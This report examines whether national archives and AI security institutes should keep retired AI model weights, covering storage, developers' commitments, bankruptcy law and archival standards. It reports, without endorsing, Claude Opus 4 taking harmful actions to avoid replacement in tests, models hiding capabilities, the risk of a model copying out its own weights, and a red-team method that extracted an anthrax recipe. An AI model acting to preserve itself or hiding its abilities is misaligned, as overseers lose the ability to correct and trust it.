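# Government archives and AI security institutes as custodians of retired AI model weights

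## What remains of a retired AI model and who keeps it now

A retired AI model is one that its developer no longer offers for general use. Developers retire models quickly. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* page lists twenty Claude versions retired between November 2024 and November 2026. After retirement, everything the model learned in training remains in a computer file, which the developer can keep, delete or give to someone else.

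Retired models could go to a public body. National archives, such as the US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA), already keep the permanent records of governments. AI security institutes are newer government offices that test advanced models, such as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Giving either kind of body the retired models of private companies would be a new arrangement. It matters most for frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time), whose developers mostly keep the files secret.

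### The file, and what it takes to run it

A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, converts text into numbers, puts those numbers through a very long series of multiplications and additions, and produces a probability for each possible next fragment of text. The weights are the numbers it multiplies by. During training, a program feeds the model enormous quantities of text and repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly to improve the model's predictions. If every copy of the weights were lost, nobody could reconstruct the model, since repeating the training would cost a great deal and still produce somewhat different weights.

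Developers of closed frontier models seldom publish how many weights their models have, but the figure is usually public for open models. *Scrapyard AI* (Böhlen and Krishna, 2026) puts Meta's Llama 4 Maverick at 400 billion. At two bytes per weight, a common format, the file is about 800 gigabytes and fits on a single consumer hard drive. Rounding the weights to fewer digits can shrink the file to a half or a quarter of that size, but the rounded model behaves a little differently, so an archive would want the original.

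The weights file contains large blocks of numbers and can't run by itself. The model code specifies how to combine those numbers, including how many layers the network has, which block multiplies what, and in which order. The model also needs a tokenizer, a small file used to split text into numbered fragments called tokens. The weights work only with the numbering used in training, so a model with the wrong tokenizer produces gibberish. Inference software loads the weights into memory, divides the work among chips and produces the answer one token at a time.

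Of everything needed to run a retired model, the chips age worst. The Nvidia accelerators of 2023 and 2024 had roughly 80 to 140 gigabytes of fast memory each, so a model of Maverick's size needs at least six of them, and usually more. Inference software relies on low-level code written for particular chips, and it may not run on the chips sold in twenty years. Engineers could rewrite it if someone had kept the model code and good notes.

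The notes are easy to neglect. Commercial models take input as a conversation in an exact format, and companies run them with standing instructions that users never see, particular settings, and often separate filters for dangerous requests. Someone who restored a chatbot from its weights alone would have the network but not quite the product that people used.

A retired model is therefore cheap to store but expensive to run. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them publicly available rise roughly in line with their number. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz identified two costs. Engineers have to keep each old model compatible with changing systems, and the company must either keep expensive machines ready for occasional requests or start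 the model afresh each time, which is slow and also expensive. He did not know how large these costs were, even to within an order of magnitude. Apart from security, a public body that only stored weights would have a modest technical job, while one that promised researchers a working model would have to run a small computing service.

### What "retiring" can mean

Retiring a model ordinarily means ending public access to it. Anthropic defines a retired model as one to which requests fail. OpenAI uses the word "shutdown" for a model that no longer accepts requests through its standard API, the interface that other companies' software uses to call the model. Ending access can take a long time. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it released GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it after complaints from subscribers who wanted more time and preferred its manner. It removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT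 again on 13 February 2026 but kept it available through the API (OpenAI, 2026). Two dated versions are due to run there until 14 January 2027.

After general access ends, the developer may keep the weights in offline storage, where nobody can send the model requests. The company can bring the model back if it still has the other components. Alternatively, the developer may keep the model running for paying subscribers, approved researchers, or a customer who rents machines to run it. OpenAI says it may offer such dedicated capacity "in some cases" after a shutdown date.

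Deletion means destroying every copy of the weights, and it is the only outcome that can't be reversed. Users can't detect it, because a failed request returns the same error message whether the weights are stored or deleted. In a post to OpenAI's community forum, *Developer api/concern gpt-4*, an independent developer who accepted that GPT-4o had to be retired asked whether the company had preserved the weights, even in cold storage, or permanently deleted them. The answer is not in OpenAI's published lifecycle terms.

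### Anthropic's commitments and Claude Opus 3

Anthropic has made the most explicit promise. On 4 November 2025, it committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, and of all models it deploys for significant internal use from then on. The commitment lasts "for, at minimum, the lifetime of Anthropic as a company" and does not cover experimental models that never reach significant use.

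Anthropic gave four reasons for preserving retired models. Two are practical: users grow attached to particular models, and researchers lose the chance to study old models alongside new ones. The third is safety. When Claude Opus 4 faced replacement in fictional test scenarios, it mostly used acceptable means to argue for its continued existence, but it took harmful actions when the scenario left it no other option. Anthropic reasons that models may behave better if retirement is actually less drastic. The fourth reason, which Anthropic calls the most speculative, is that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally. How far these reasons apply to a public custodian is a separate question about the case for preservation.

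The company also committed to interviewing each model when it announces the model's coming retirement. Staff ask the model about its development and use, record any preferences about future models, and store the transcripts and a written report with the weights. Anthropic did not promise to act on the preferences. In a pilot, Claude Sonnet 3.6 gave broadly neutral answers about its own retirement and asked for a standard interview procedure and more support for users who had come to value particular models. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol and published a pilot support page. Several people quoted by Mowshowitz doubted that interviews by the company's own employees would bring out what a model expresses elsewhere, and some wanted outside interviewers. Mowshowitz was not persuaded that what these critics saw elsewhere was any closer to the real model, but he also favoured a wider range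 of interviews.

Claude Opus 3, retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the whole process, and Anthropic did much more than store it. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, the model, although formally retired, stayed available to every paying subscriber of the Claude website and to API users who request it. Anthropic said it intends to grant those requests liberally. In its interview, Opus 3 had expressed interest in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works", so the company gave it a newsletter, with weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review the essays and post them by hand, but do not edit them. Anthropic chose Opus 3 for this treatment partly because many users and researchers were fond of it, and declined to promise the same for every later model.

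In *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* (2026), Fiora Starlight, writing on behalf of the research group Anima Labs, objects to withdrawing models from service. She reports evidence that many older Claude models are strongly averse to their own deprecation. Preserving the weights would not address her objection, whichever institution kept them.

The text of the November 2025 commitments was unchanged in October 2026, but Anthropic has restated them differently in its constitution for Claude, the document that describes the character and values it wants the models to have. In the version online in late November 2026, Anthropic makes an exception for extreme cases, such as a legal requirement to delete the weights. It also adds that it will try to find a way to preserve the weights if the company ceases to exist.

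The addition partly answers an objection that Mowshowitz reported when the commitments first appeared, that a promise limited to the company's lifetime makes the models' survival depend on the firm's. He thought it practical for Anthropic to ensure that others would take over the weights if the company ceased to exist, and hold them until they were safe to release. A promise to "try to find a way" falls short of that. It doesn't name a successor or set aside money, and an insolvent company may have little say in what happens to its assets. If there is an opening for public custody anywhere, it is probably in taking over the weights when the company can no longer keep them.

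### What other developers have said

Under its public terms, OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and less for specialised and preview versions. Its only public remark about what happens to the weights concerns GPT-4. When that model left ChatGPT in 2025, the chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company would keep the weights on a "special hard drive" and give them to historians in the future, as quoted in TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4*. He named no recipient or date, but this is a rare case of a developer talking about giving retired weights to somebody outside the company.

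Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* describes similar terms at Google, whose DeepMind laboratory develops the Gemini models. "Deprecation" is the announcement, and "shutdown" is when the service goes off. These terms define when requests stop working, but not what happens to the model file. In its survey of what becomes of old models, Tom's Guide credits only Anthropic with a public pledge to preserve weights, and Mowshowitz had seen nothing comparable from other laboratories in November 2025. This evidence covers public promises and doesn't show what laboratories do with old weights. Storage is cheap compared with training, so it would be surprising if the large developers routinely threw old weights away, but apart from Anthropic's pledge, nothing they have published would prevent it.

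Anyone can download the weights of Meta's Llama models and of the models that Mistral, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen team have released openly. Public sites such as Hugging Face host copies, along with thousands of altered versions. Tom's Guide points out that no single company can switch such a model off. An archive might still usefully keep an authenticated original with its code and documentation, but it would not need to keep the weights secret, so the difficult questions about public custody arise with closed weights.

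### Custody, title, access and permitted use

"Giving the weights to an archive" can describe very different transactions, because the developer usually holds four things that can be transferred separately.

Suppose a developer retires a model and sends an encrypted copy of the weights to a national archive. The archive has custody, which means it possesses the file and has a duty to keep it safe. The developer keeps title, or legal ownership of the copy and the rights in it. A third party, perhaps a foundation or a law firm, holds the decryption key. The deposit agreement permits only storage and forbids anyone to run the model, so no one has access, which is the ability to put questions to the model or test it.

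Each term can change while the others stay the same. If the developer went bankrupt, title might pass to a buyer while the archive kept the file. If the agreement let approved researchers query the model on a secure machine, they would gain access without possessing the weights, and the agreement could still forbid them to retrain the model. The archive in the example cannot run the model or leak it in usable form, but it can lose the file. Losing the key would also make the model unusable, and splitting the key among several holders is one remedy.

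Libraries already draw part of this distinction. *The University of Virginia AI Protocol*, from the university's library, applies its rules on using AI with archival collections to material the library owns by gift, purchase or transfer, but not to material on deposit.

None of the candidate archives or AI security institutes appears to keep retired commercial frontier weights in this way. Some public institutions handle models for other purposes. The National Library of Norway has run an AI laboratory since 2018 and shares the models it makes for current use. Brygfjeld (2025) describes a new role for the library in providing language models to society free of charge.

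The nearest case to a government body holding a company's closed weights is at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs and maintains American nuclear weapons. According to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI brought the weights of o3, then one of its leading models, to the laboratory in May 2025 in locked metal briefcases under armed guard. The laboratory runs the model on Venado, a supercomputer with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, which by that August was on a classified network and also serving researchers at the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore laboratories (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). Los Alamos has custody of the weights and access to them, and may use them for purposes that include national security research. Neither source mentions a transfer of ownership or terms for what happens to the copy later.

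OpenAI will shut down o3 on its API on 11 December 2026. If Los Alamos still has its copy then, an American government laboratory will hold the weights of a retired commercial frontier model, even though no one set out to archive it.

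## The argument for giving retired weights to a public body

A national archive or an AI security institute could accept retired weights while their developer is still in business, or take them over when it fails. The case for doing so has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Some retired weights are worth keeping.
2. Nobody can rely on developers to keep them for decades.
3. A public body is likelier to last, and has no commercial reason to delete the weights or exploit them.
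4. A public body can keep them safe.
5. Therefore a public body should have custody of them.

The conclusion also depends on the unstated assumption that no other custodian would do better. A foundation or a university library might also outlive a developer, and neither has armed forces that might want the model. Whether public bodies last longer and can keep weights safe depends on their records and the laws that govern them, which this report covers later. It first covers the value of old weights and the reliability of developers, because there is little reason to consider archives if either premise fails.

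### What a kept model is good for

A custodian can hold a sealed copy (an encrypted file that nobody runs) or a copy that approved people can run. The kind it needs depends on the reason for keeping the model.

The most disputed reason is moral. Some AI models may turn out to be moral patients, beings whose welfare counts for its own sake. People might then owe them something, and keeping their weights preserves the chance to treat them well later. *On model weight preservation*, Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström's response to Anthropic's commitments, leaves open whether AI systems are sentient but recommends some precaution.

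*Model weight preservation*, an essay in the newsletter Meditations on Digital Minds, is more sceptical. Its subtitle describes the policy as "good as a precedent, doubtful as a direct intervention", and the doubt is about what would survive. Following the philosopher David Chalmers, the author considers three candidates: the model as an abstract object, a particular piece of hardware running it, and a "thread" (the series of hardware runs that makes up one conversation).

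The author argues that keeping the abstract model in existence may be like keeping a dead person's DNA. If scientists later used the DNA to create people who led happy lives, the dead person would not have survived as any of them, and their happiness would not make up for any suffering in the dead person's life. The author concedes that weights encode a model's psychology while DNA does not encode a person's. But even if someone in a distant galaxy had both your genes and your psychology, that person's survival would not be yours.

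If the moral patient is the hardware, preserving it would mean keeping the machines that run the model. Three chatbots estimated that storing one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would cost under $100 a year, and that keeping all the machines that run it would cost between a million and a hundred million times as much. These are guesses, but keeping the machines would be unaffordable even if the estimates were far off.

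The author finds one view on which storage might help. A model running on one machine might live on, in some sense, in any copy that it causes to share its psychology. The author therefore suggests keeping the weights on their original hardware, from which every other copy descends. An archive that followed this suggestion would ask for the original machine. The author also wants developers to ask the models what they would prefer. In conversation with the author, instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 said they would rather have their weights modified than preserved exactly, which conflicts with an archive's purpose.

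The remaining argument is the value of the precedent. The essay describes Anthropic's commitment as a rare case of an AI company acting partly out of concern for digital minds, and suggests it may make more effective measures easier to adopt later. A sealed copy is enough to set that precedent, but anyone who wanted to make amends to a model would eventually have to run it.

Anthropic's safety reason is that models may resist retirement less if it is less drastic, and a sealed copy is enough for that too. Häggström thinks this is misguided, because if people have to adopt a policy for fear of provoking an AI, they should never have built and deployed it. His objection is a good reason not to deploy such models, but it has less force once they are in use. The essay's objection is harder to answer. An AI agent might reason about its weights as the essay does about DNA, and conclude that storing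 them does nothing for it. Training the agent to believe otherwise would be brittle, and would treat it as an adversary when the hope is to cooperate with it.

Research is a stronger argument, and it requires a working copy of the model. Häggström considers it fairly uncontroversial that researchers need old models to measure how fast capabilities improve. If someone invents a better test for deception in 2030, researchers could apply it to models from 2024 and find out when the behaviour began, which they couldn't learn from scores recorded in 2024. Some of this research also involves reading the numbers inside the network as it runs, so a custodian would have to do more than relay questions and answers.

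After an accident, the model may be evidence. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI in 2024 after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. The parties settled in October 2026, but *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) points out that nobody has established whether the company trained its models on the boy's chats. Investigators might learn more from the training records and from testing the models. For the tests, they would need the exact version, with its instructions, settings and filters, and proof that nobody had altered it. A custodian can prove this by publishing a hash, a short code computed from the file that changes if the file does. The custodian can keep the copy sealed until an inquiry begins, but someone must then be able to run the model.

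Historians can wait longest for access to retired weights. With a working chatbot from 2025, a historian in 2075 could ask questions nobody thought of at the time, instead of relying on transcripts of what people did ask. The archive can keep its copy sealed until then, provided it also keeps the code, the tokenizer and the notes. A selection of models would probably be enough for historians.

Users who are attached to a model want to keep talking to it, which a sealed copy would not let them do. Häggström understands why a company would keep an old model available for them, although he regards the attachment to GPT-4o as misguided. To satisfy these users, a public body would have to run a chatbot service indefinitely, which is a poor fit for an archive or a security institute.

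Some retired weights are worth keeping for research, evidence and history, whatever one thinks about the moral status of models. All three uses eventually require a copy that runs, so a custodian that promised only to store the weights would postpone most of the benefit.

### The case for deletion

Häggström accepts that there is a considerable case for keeping weights, but argues against promising to do so. He has little confidence in the tests developers run for dangerous capabilities before releasing a new model, partly because a capable model may hide what it can do. People have also kept discovering new capabilities months after a model's release, at least since GPT-4 in 2023.

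Häggström imagines that a widely used model turns out to be extremely dangerous, perhaps because it can help build biological weapons, break into computer systems or improve itself. The developer must be able to shut it down at once, and he suggests sprinkler systems filled with gasoline for this. If the developer kept the weights after that, an outsider might steal them, or the model itself or a related AI might copy them out. In his view, when the danger is severe enough, keeping the weights is reckless and the developer should break its promise to preserve them. He thinks this situation is plausible enough that Anthropic should not have made the promise.

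Public custody could increase the risk of theft. If the developer keeps its own copy and deposits another, thieves can target either copy or intercept the transfer. A repository holding several developers' models would be an especially attractive target. Deposit reduces the risk only if the developer then deletes its own copy and the public body has better security.

A commenter on Häggström's post suggested a compromise. The dangerous weights would go to a maximum-security facility with no network connection, where safety researchers could work out why the model behaved as it did. After a set date, the facility would permanently delete the weights. This would make it much harder for the model to escape and give thieves less time to steal the weights. It would protect less against a dishonest employee, since research requires giving people access. The custodian would also have to be willing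 to destroy part of its collection on schedule, which conflicts with an archive's usual purpose.

*Model weight preservation* calls Häggström's concern "fairly compelling". The author considers the reply that an unconditional promise might help people make deals with AI agents whose goals differ from ours, but doubts that anyone would believe such a promise and expects one with safety exceptions to be more credible. Anthropic's constitution for Claude now makes an exception for extreme cases.

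Deleting a model doesn't recover copies that someone has already stolen, and it leaves defenders without the model they need to test their defences. A stored model also becomes less dangerous once anyone can download an equally capable one, because a thief then gains little by stealing it, though nobody can say in advance how long that will take. Still, I don't think these replies defeat Häggström's argument when it is applied to the worst models, for as long as they remain unusually dangerous. A custodian would therefore need the power to refuse a model and to destroy one it had accepted.

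Privacy is a separate reason to delete models. They can retain personal information from their training data, and Jones notes that it can sometimes be extracted. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission required WW International and its subsidiary Kurbo to destroy certain children's data and any models or algorithms built from it. An earlier order required the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built on biometric data. European data protection authorities have also named deleting a model as a possible remedy. A public body could therefore be holding weights that a regulator wants destroyed.

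### Whether developers will keep them

Storage costs are unlikely to prevent developers from keeping retired weights. *Proof of Retention*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates them at well under 0.1% of the cost of training. Because outsiders can't detect a deletion, the post proposes a public register, similar to a register of deeds, that would use cryptographic tools to check that the weights still exist. Until something like this exists, outsiders have to rely on the developer's promise, and new managers or owners may not feel bound by it.

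A developer may also fail. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) found it very plausible that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would bankrupt most frontier AI start-ups. That estimate used valuations that are now well out of date, including about $60 billion for Anthropic, which the paper described as the start-up most likely to raise more money. The largest developers are much bigger today, but smaller ones have less protection, and Chafetz, Mushahwar and colleagues (2026), writing for bankruptcy practitioners, expect more AI bankruptcies.

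Character.AI, where people talk with invented characters, is the most instructive case so far. The company behind it, Character Technologies, filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026. Chapter 11 lets a company keep operating while a court supervises how its debts are handled and any sale of its assets. The company was losing $8 million to $9 million a month and faced lawsuits alleging that its chatbots had pushed children towards suicide and self-harm, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026).

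Disney won a permanent, non-exclusive licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property for $20 million. The app, brand, AI models and user accounts went to Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, whose bid was worth over $32 million, including $24.7 million in cash. The sale is not yet final. The company's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), gives 7 and 8 December for the court hearing and around 31 December as the expected completion date.

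Smirks and Pangs had existed for one day when Character.AI chose it as the opening bidder (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). Character.AI asked the court to keep the name of the bidder's financial backer confidential, but the judge made disclosure a condition of approving the opening bid. The backer was Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm (Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

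Character.AI's models are passing to a buyer that intends to keep running the service, so nobody is planning to discard them. But the company's announcement doesn't mention any duty to preserve them. *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) reported that the standard contract the company drew up in November for buyers of these assets sold them "as is". The contract contained none of the nine conditions on user data that 39 states and the District of Columbia had set in October.

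By late November, 42 attorneys general were objecting to the proposed terms of the sale. Those terms would have let the buyer ignore Character.AI's privacy policies and resell the data, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). One of those policies had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The data covered more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Jones says the states asked the judge to exclude from the sale certain sensitive data and the models trained on it, citing the Federal Trade Commission's destruction orders. The announced deal excludes the accounts and data of under-18s but still includes the models.

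### What bankruptcy does to a promise

Character.AI had made no known pledge to preserve its weights, but a developer that had made one would face the same bankruptcy law. Section 541 of the US Bankruptcy Code places virtually all of a bankrupt company's legal and equitable interests in an "estate", as the law firm Morgan Lewis (2026) explains. Another firm, Baker Donelson, lists fine-tuned weights among an AI company's most valuable assets. The people running the estate have a duty to obtain value for its creditors, and weights may sell for more if the buyer knows nobody else has a copy.

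Section 363 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company sell its assets. Character.AI's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) proposed to sell the company's assets "free and clear of all liens, claims, interests, and encumbrances", as far as section 363 allows. A buyer on these terms gets the weights without most of the obligations the old company had attached to them.

How far a company's promise to preserve model weights binds a later buyer depends on the promise's legal form. A statement on the company's website is probably not a contract, because nobody gave anything in return for it. There may be no one with standing to enforce it, and the buyer can ignore it.

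A signed agreement to give an archive the weights in future is better, but section 365 of the US Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company reject contracts that both sides have yet to complete. Rejection counts as a breach, so the archive could claim damages alongside the other unsecured creditors, but it would be unlikely to get the weights. To win damages, it would have to persuade a court that losing an old model had cost it a specific amount of money.

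A completed deposit is stronger still. If the developer has given the archive a copy of the weights and title to that copy, the company no longer owns it. If the archive has only custody, the bankruptcy estate still owns the copy and may demand it back or sell it. Even a gift carries some risk if the developer makes it shortly before failing, because bankruptcy law can undo certain transfers by an insolvent company that received too little in return.

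Bankruptcy law protects customers' personal information more than it protects retired model weights. When a sale might break a company's privacy policy, the law provides for an independent ombudsman to advise the judge. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the US Trustee, the Justice Department's bankruptcy watchdog, asked for an ombudsman in the Character.AI case after finding the privacy policy "ambiguous", and that the court can restrict what the company sells. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) reports that, according to North Carolina's attorney general, the ombudsman's review also covers AI-related assets. But the ombudsman advises on privacy, and the Bankruptcy Code has no equivalent for someone who wants an old model preserved.

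A statute requiring companies to preserve or deposit weights would have more force than a promise to do so. The attorneys general argue that bankruptcy does not free a company from the laws that protect sensitive data, and the same could hold for a legal duty to preserve or deposit weights.

Retired models would be especially at risk in such a sale. A buyer who wants a working business has reason to look after the current model, but old ones earn nothing, and their files may sit on rented storage that nobody remembers to pay for. This is my inference, since the accounts of the Character.AI sale do not cover what will happen to its older versions. The premise about developers is therefore sound as a description of what binds them, but much weaker as a prediction that they will delete anything.

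Disney's licence suggests one way to preserve weights after a developer fails. Because the licence is non-exclusive, Disney could acquire rights in some of the technology while another company bought the business. An archive could seek a copy on similar terms, for storage only, but it would have to ask while the court was still deciding. In the Character.AI case, the auction took place only seven weeks after the bankruptcy filing.

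## What national archives and AI security institutes hold and do today

An archive that wanted a failing developer's model weights would have a few weeks to claim them. It would need the legal power to accept them, engineers to check that the delivery was complete, and money to keep the model usable for decades. National archives are used to planning that far ahead but have little experience with software that has to run. AI security institutes have the expertise to test models, though their published mandates don't include keeping them.

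### How national archives take things in

NARA holds more than 13 billion pages of US federal records, along with photographs, film, maps and a growing number of electronic files. In 2024 it had fewer than 3,000 staff and roughly $430 million for operating expenses.

The US National Archives and Records Administration (NARA) takes only the few per cent of government records that it judges permanently valuable. Each agency agrees a schedule with NARA that sets how long the agency will keep each type of record. At the scheduled time, the agency transfers the permanent records and NARA assumes legal custody. Archivists then check the files, describe them in a catalogue and open them to the public, unless a restriction such as classification or privacy applies.

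The UK National Archives does similar work with about 600 staff. Departments follow its guidance in choosing which records to preserve permanently, and normally transfer them by the time they are 20 years old. That delay does little harm to paper, but a chatbot that a department used in 2026 might arrive in 2046, when nobody sells the chips it ran on.

Both routes begin with a government body that made or used the record, but a company's retired model would come from the company. US law lets the head of NARA accept material from private sources if it is worth keeping as evidence of the government's own organisation, decisions and transactions. A model that an agency used to assess benefit claims might pass that test. One that mostly helped students with essays probably would not, so Congress might have to widen NARA's mandate before it could collect commercial models in general. The UK's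 Public Records Act 1958 is less restrictive because it lets the national archive acquire records and accept gifts and loans, though in practice the archive leaves most business records to other repositories.

NARA uses AI as a customer. The National Archives' *Inventory of NARA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use Cases* lists Google's Gemini in the agency's office software and an OpenAI service, rented through Microsoft's cloud, that tags about 2 million digital records for museum visitors. In one pilot, staff are comparing how well a custom model on Amazon's cloud and a Google service find personal information in digitised records. In another, they are testing AI search on presidential email. These projects give NARA some staff who understand what models do, but no practice in looking after one, because the suppliers run the machines and decide when to retire each version.

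Archivists have usually dealt with ageing software by asking for text, tables and images in widely used formats that many programs can open. The UK National Archives also runs PRONOM, a public register of file formats and the software that reads them. Relying on common formats works for a spreadsheet, which is still informative as a plain table, but not for weights, which are useless without working software.

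### The standard model of a digital archive

Digital archives commonly plan their work around the Open Archival Information System (OAIS), a reference model that space agencies developed and that is now an international standard. OAIS defines what an archive must do but does not prescribe equipment. Its central requirement is that the people an archive serves, known as the "designated community", can understand the material without help from whoever produced it.

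Under OAIS, a producer sends the archive a submission package, the archive turns it into an archival package for storage, and a user receives a dissemination package. For a retired model, the developer would submit the weights and everything needed to run them as they ran in the public product. The archive would check that the submission was complete, compute hashes, and record where each file came from, who had handled it and who may use it. The dissemination package could leave out the weights and provide only a session on a secure machine or answers to a researcher's questions.

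The hardest part of the archival package is representation information, the OAIS term for whatever turns stored bits into something a person can understand. For a model, this is a long chain that runs from the file format and model code through a programming library and the chip maker's software to the chips. Under OAIS, the archive can stop documenting at the point where its designated community, the users it is meant to serve, already knows the rest. An archive serving AI engineers in 2026 therefore doesn't need to explain common programming libraries, while one serving historians in 2075 will probably need to provide a working chat window.

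The archive therefore has to choose whom it serves and keep track of what those people know and what equipment they can get. When something needed to use the model is about to become unavailable, the archive can rewrite the software for new machines or build an emulator, a program that imitates the old ones. Each time, it has to show that it still has the same model.

Comparing transcripts is a poor way to show this. Computers round their results, so adding the same numbers in a different order gives slightly different totals, and new chips order the additions differently. The most probable token usually stays the same, but where two tokens are nearly tied, the restored model may pick the other one, and the rest of the answer then changes. A better test would use a set of prompts deposited with the original model's probabilities for each next token. The custodian could run the prompts on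 the new machines and check that the probabilities matched within a small margin.

OAIS also requires an archive to obtain enough control over the material to preserve it, including legal permission to copy and convert it. A sealed deposit gives the archive very little control. With an encrypted file and no key, staff can confirm that no bit has changed, but they can't tell whether the file contains the right model or whether the tokenizer matches. If the agreement permits only storage, they can't adapt the software either. Someone could at least load and test the model before sealing it. After that, the archive would be providing safe storage, and its OAIS duty to keep the model usable would be suspended until somebody opened the file, perhaps decades later when the original engineers were gone.

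Physicists have already run into some of these problems. *Managing Research Data in Big Science* (Gray, Carozzi and Woan, 2011) applied OAIS to data from gravitational-wave detectors, using "long term" in the OAIS sense of more than one generation of technology. The LIGO project then held hundreds of terabytes, several hundred times the size of the Llama 4 Maverick file, but the paper did not treat volume as the most significant difficulty. It pointed to the custom analysis software, which could take "specialised and unwritten knowledge" to use. Scientists had written that software for immediate needs, with little thought for what would happen after the experiment ended.

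A developer's inference software is probably in a similar condition, since engineers change it constantly to serve current models. Gray and colleagues noted that big science rarely produces commercially sensitive data, so the people who understood the LIGO files had no commercial reason to keep quiet about them. A weights archive would lack that advantage.

### What the institutes are for

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which is about three years old, tests leading models, researches safeguards and advises policymakers to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It is well funded for its size, and reports a budget of £66 million per financial year and more than 100 technical staff. It also has priority access to a publicly funded computing programme worth over £1.5 billion, so it is among the best placed of the candidate custodians to run a large model.

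The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes how four experts asked a chatbot for the ingredients of anthrax and, when it refused, used an algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave a full recipe. The team also broke through the safeguards on the newest version of ChatGPT in about six hours. In other tests, models attempted a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled human about 20 hours. Testers can do all of this by sending a model prompts and giving it tools, without possessing its weights.

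CAISI, recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), is much smaller. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. According to *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a page from NIST, the US standards agency that houses it, the center makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models and represents American interests in international standards, but the page does not list preservation among the center's tasks.

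Germany approved an institute of its own in June 2026, which is too new to have a record as a custodian.

The institutes also tell the public less than archives do. An archive publishes a catalogue, so people know what it holds even when they can't see it. AISI publishes some of its research but shares much of it only with certain agencies and companies, The New York Times reported. When an MP asked in January 2026 which developers had given AISI early access, the minister Kanishka Narayan replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on models being tested, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The American center had stopped publishing its safety reports on certain models by August 2026, according to ABC News, and Congress asked why. This secrecy may suit a testing body, but if an institute held retired weights on the same terms, outsiders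 might never learn which models it had or whether it still had them.

### Weights or only access

Published accounts of the testing agreements describe access to models, but none establishes that an institute keeps a closed model's weights. The first American agreements date from 2024, when NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that the center, then called the U.S. AI Safety Institute, would "receive access to major new models" from Anthropic and OpenAI before and after public release. In May 2026 the center added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated the earlier ones. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

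That announcement goes further than the earlier one by adding that developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that the agreements support testing in classified environments. A classified network is normally cut off from the internet, so testers inside it can't call the developer's ordinary service. Somebody has to install the model there, as OpenAI did at Los Alamos. The developer or a cloud company could do this and keep control of the weights, so classified testing doesn't prove that CAISI possesses any. Such testing is still the most likely way for a testing agency to end up holding weights. The announcement gives no time limit for access and doesn't mention returning or deleting anything afterwards.

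AISI also sometimes gets access to material that developers don't release publicly. It has thanked Anthropic and OpenAI for "non-public tooling and safeguard details". According to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, Anthropic said in September 2025 that it had given government researchers systems at several stages of development, along with configurations it doesn't offer to the public. But The New York Times reported that AISI's researchers aren't told how the leading models are trained, and records of that training are among the documentation an archive would most want.

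This access depends on the developer's consent. In September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1, to AISI, according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). AISI has no regulatory power, so it couldn't require Anthropic to do so. A government spokesperson responded that AISI was still working with Anthropic and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In June 2026 the US government was still asking Meta to share its models with it, according to Moon's *US government reportedly urging Meta to share its AI models* (2026).

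NIST lists CAISI assessments of two Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The center may well have kept its copies of the weights, which would make it a small-scale holder, but nobody needs to guard them because anyone can download them.

### Executive Order 14409

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that gives pre-release access a more formal basis. Section 3 instructed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA to set up two things within 60 days.

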